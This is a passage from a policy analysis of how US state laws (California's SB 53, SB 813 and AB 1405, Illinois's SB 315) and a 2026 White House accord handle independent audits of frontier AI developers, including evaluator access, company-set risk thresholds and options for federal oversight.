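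A company might hire an auditor anyway to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit done to one of the identified standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. SB 813 reduces this risk by letting the court reject a favourable audit. But a company could still show the court a favourable audit and not mention an unfavourable one unless the other side obtained it.

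### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR reported that they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

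A company could keep the promise about outsiders by giving a team of model testers several months with an unreleased system, or by hiring a consulting firm to read its policies for a week. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before release, and SecureBio disclosed that it got four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

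Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator who refuses four days of access may get none, while the company can look for a less demanding evaluator. The accord gives companies a reason to hire more evaluators but does little to help evaluators negotiate for more time or access.

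In the table, a dash means that the accord's terms on that point are unconfirmed.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | California, January 2026; New York, January 2027 | Illinois; audits from January 2028 | California; criteria due by January 2028 | California; registration compulsory from January 2029 | National; signed September 2026 |
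| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers; audits only for large ones | Auditors that seek designation | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Six companies |
| What outsiders check | No outside audit required | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Risks of an AI system or model, if a company hires an IVO | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Safety practices |
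| Who picks and pays | No auditor required | The developer | The company | Normally the company | — |
| Ties barred | None, as no audit is required | Financial interests; pay based on results | Dependence on the company's management; pay based on results | Ties likely to impair independence; recent relevant jobs; job talks during the audit | — |
| What becomes public | Frameworks and model reports | Redacted audit report and summary | Criteria for IVOs | Details of registered auditors, but not their audit reports | — |
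| After a bad result | Civil penalties for breaking the law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the law or its framework | No set penalty for the company | No set penalty for the company | No legal penalty |

### How a lax framework can pass

SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But it lets each developer decide which capabilities could create that risk and how to test for them. A company can therefore set a threshold too high for a dangerous model to reach, and pass its audit by following that threshold.

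Suppose two developers test similar models on a harmless ten-stage task that stands in for making a biological weapon. The first developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model gives usable help with four or more stages. The second developer's framework sets the threshold at nine. Both models give usable help with seven. The first developer adds the safeguards but finishes one of them two weeks after release. The second releases its model without any extra safeguards.

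The auditor could report a material deviation at the first company and full compliance at the second, even though the second company's model is more dangerous. The attorney general could also fine the first company for breaking its framework. Company lawyers would have good reason to recommend a higher threshold, or wording so vague that nobody could prove a violation.

A developer can also change its framework, but SB 315 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause as long as it explained why. That would give critics a chance to object, but the law does not let the auditor or the state reject the new framework for being too weak.

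SB 315's ban on materially misleading statements provides some protection. If the second developer's scientists had privately concluded that help with seven stages was dangerous, the company could not safely tell the public that the model posed no serious risk. But the ban does not apply to statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and experts could reasonably disagree about where to put the threshold, so it works better against dishonesty than against poor judgement.

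Auditing a company against its own framework is still worthwhile when the framework contains a clear promise. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have checked whether the company followed its halt rule when it restarted its largest training run in August, and published the answer. An audit would have helped less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI cancelled that model's release using a standard that was not in its framework.

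### Would fixed standards soon be out of date?

The usual defence of company-written thresholds is that lawmakers cannot update technical rules fast enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report defends SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

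Two models solved AISI's Zero Energy test sooner than its designers had expected, which supports part of this argument. If a law had allowed the release only of models that failed that test, lawmakers would soon have had to decide whether to change the test or block every new frontier model. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws may also become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

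But the argument does not justify leaving the decision entirely to the developer. A law could set the level of acceptable harm and require developers to persuade a public agency that their thresholds are strict enough. The agency could update its guidance as tests improve. The EU's Code already requires signatories to justify their risk levels to the AI Office. Alternatively, Illinois could ask auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. Auditors would sometimes disagree, but the public would learn when one considered a threshold reckless.

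Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its system for evaluating AI and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also stress choices such as how detailed a framework must be, which would determine how much an auditor could check. The "verify" half of their approach remains weak in California, where a developer can still decline every outside assessment.

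The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves show that the small pool of experts is a problem for policy advice as well as for audits. They do not undermine the report's argument about outdated standards, which readers can assess for themselves.

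### Options for a federal system

State laws can only partly replace national rules. SB 315 allows for this by letting a developer comply through designated federal rules if those rules are at least substantially equivalent. Among other things, the federal rules must require independent outside audits and incident reporting. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because its signatories can withdraw without breaking any law.

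The Center for Democracy and Technology describes proposals from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. Some would create a market of private verifiers that certify models against specific claims. Others would assign testing to a single independent or semi-independent organisation, require a government body to approve systems before release, or place outside assessors within the companies.

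A market of verifiers could draw on many kinds of expertise and expand quickly. But if developers can choose their own verifier, the market would recreate the incentives that made Gujarat's auditors unreliable. A single testing organisation would remove that choice, though its mistakes would affect every developer. A government body with the power to approve releases could also reject a company's lax threshold, which no auditor can do under SB 315.

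American bank supervision offers a model for such a body. Federal supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks year-round, and the banks cannot replace an examiner who asks difficult questions. AI examiners would still need technical skill, access to unreleased models and protection from political pressure. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, which suggests recruiting enough examiners could take years.

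Not all developers have resisted binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed federal legislation, while the White House accord let its six signatories promise outside scrutiny without federal legislation. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide evidence for a national policy. Illinois may provide more relevant evidence about audits, but its first ones are not due until 2028. Unless another government acts sooner, American lawmakers will have to decide on a federal system before they know whether compulsory audits of frontier developers reveal anything the companies would not have disclosed themselves.
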